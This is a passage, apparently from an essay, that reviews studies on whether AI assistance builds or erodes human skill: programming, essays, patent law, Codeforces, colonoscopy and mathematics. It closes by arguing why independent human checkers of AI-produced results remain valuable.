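Programmers with access to the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although those two numbers give about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to checking a model's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

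Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
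| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Some programmers may have been more curious, which could explain both their questions and their higher scores. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which require users to ask fewer questions than a chat assistant does.

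Other trials have found that people do worse once AI help is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports experiments on 1,222 people with tasks that included mathematics and reading. After a short period with AI, people did worse on their own and gave up more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

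These experiments cover short periods, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it. A supervisor who sees only a student's AI-assisted work is therefore likely to overrate how well the student can work without it.

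### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite, also using GPT-4o. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use AI, and about 70% of them did.

On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, but this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Cheating may explain a little of the first gain, but nobody broke the rules at the second session. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays the first time, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were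 no better than the other students'. Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

The instructions may explain much of the conflict between Contractor and Reyes's result and Shen and Tamkin's. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. The subjects and tests differed too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, it's bad news for learning on the job, since employers mostly pay for finished work.

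How much people learn from working with AI also seems to depend on their experience. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a trial of an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part for three months. On a final task without AI, lawyers who'd had the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better than the control group. But the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers. Juniors showed no average gain, and more of them did either well or badly. Autor and his co-authors suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can gain lasting skill from AI's help.

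This would fit the AES project, where two experienced researchers learned enough cryptography in about a month to validate the attack. It also fits a trial at the University of Minnesota with upper-level law students, who already had some legal training. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in a project did better when they later worked without it, which surprised the researchers.

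AI also gives people access to work they couldn't have attempted before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed described such work, though that figure doesn't show whether they could do or check it unaided. Students with few teachers nearby may have no other help than a model. For this reason, Kaneenika Sinha, a mathematician at IISER Pune, sees models as a useful learning aid in India, according to *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* in The Indian Express.

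### Longer records from contests and clinics

Nobody has randomly assigned people to years of training with or without AI, so the longer-term evidence is observational. Yao followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick fixes.

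After ChatGPT's release, a pattern of this kind that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among people who had also reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. He suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI as a substitute for practice, leaving those who use it to help them practise. But people who chose easier problems would show a similar pattern and might also learn less.

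The best-known claim that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures. In the three months before four centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The doctors may have lost some skill, but differences in patients or season may explain the drop.

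Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
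| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no lasting gain or loss. A small loss is still possible, since the figures for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Neither study had a randomly chosen control group, and spotting a polyp is very different from judging a new attack on a cipher. Together, the two studies give little support to a confident claim that experts quickly lose their skills.

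### Who will want to train?

Training methods help only if enough people want to enter the field. In September and early October 2026, Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that 9% thought it had risen. The Indian outlet Aaj Tak reports that about 76% expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, and that a similar share felt less motivated to do research.

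Brandenberger and colleagues asked people about their expectations and didn't count vacancies, appointments or people leaving the field. They also recorded only whether someone's chance had fallen, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. The survey, which they call an informal temperature check, spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI's large October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so opinions may have changed since.

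The written answers are more useful for understanding how training is changing. One respondent can now resolve questions about a paper without waiting to see an adviser. Another asks AI to explain difficult arguments step by step and finds it harder each time to work through one alone. A third says that when AI offers five ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a sixth. A fourth felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker" after several professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check. The people best able to check such work may choose another career if checking is all that remains of the job.

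### Keeping some work unaided

In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof (2026) advises students to do assigned exercises without AI, and compares using it for them to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. In research, he recommends trying a problem before asking a model, asking for hints before a full solution, and writing the final proof oneself. The high-school trial provides some support for using hints.

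Etingof also encourages students to use AI for many other tasks, such as explaining proofs and finding references. In a section on generating examples, his colleague Andrew Sutherland recommends giving models work that might once have been "an entire research project in itself". This is efficient, but a beginner could have learned from doing that kind of project. The mathematician who started with tedious calculations would give such projects to PhD students even when ChatGPT could do them.

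Yao describes a compromise from an MIT committee on teaching, which suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment forbids it. Students would then have a reason to use AI in ways that help them learn, and teachers would find out whether they had learned. For researchers, the equivalent might be an unaided oral exam on a paper they wrote with AI.

Getting people to work without AI would be much harder if no one supervised them. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the second group had received stricter warnings. Students also compete for jobs. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey avoids AI to learn, but sees that other students who use it publish more. Students can't solve that problem individually, so departments would have to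 protect time for unaided work and take it into account when hiring. No one has yet tested any of these proposals with doctoral students for long enough to show whether they become better researchers.

### Does it matter if models check better?

The loss of human expertise would matter less if models soon became better than people at checking. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who joined OpenAI's safety team in July, told Understanding AI that he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work very shortly. But many of the other mathematicians interviewed for the article, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, expected AI to continue complementing people.

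People are already almost unnecessary for checking attacks that can be tested by running them and proofs written in Lean. A field with many such results could lose most of its experts without accepting more false results, as long as a few people could still read the definitions, but it would lose understanding. Pagel thinks the Riemann proof almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

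Human expertise matters more for results like the AES attack, where somebody has to judge an argument about the resources an attack needs. People also need a way to know whether models have become better at judging such arguments. They could plant errors in sound arguments and count how many a model finds, but planting subtle errors takes expertise. In the physics test, the experts' training let them confirm that the model was right and they were wrong, while people without that training would have had to trust its answer.

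An expert who is a worse checker than the model can also be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and a model catches 95 of the errors while a person catches only 80. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the person will find about four of the five errors that the model missed. Someone who learned the subject from the same model may tend to miss the same errors and find only one of the five. Yao cites research in which advice from AI made people's answers more alike and caused them to lose some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. This seems the best reason to train some researchers partly without AI, since it applies even if they are no better than the model.

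To find those four errors, the person would have to read all 905 results that the model had passed. That would be worth the time for attacks on a cipher that protects banks, but probably not for hundreds of minor theorems. A field that had people check only its most important results would need far fewer experts.
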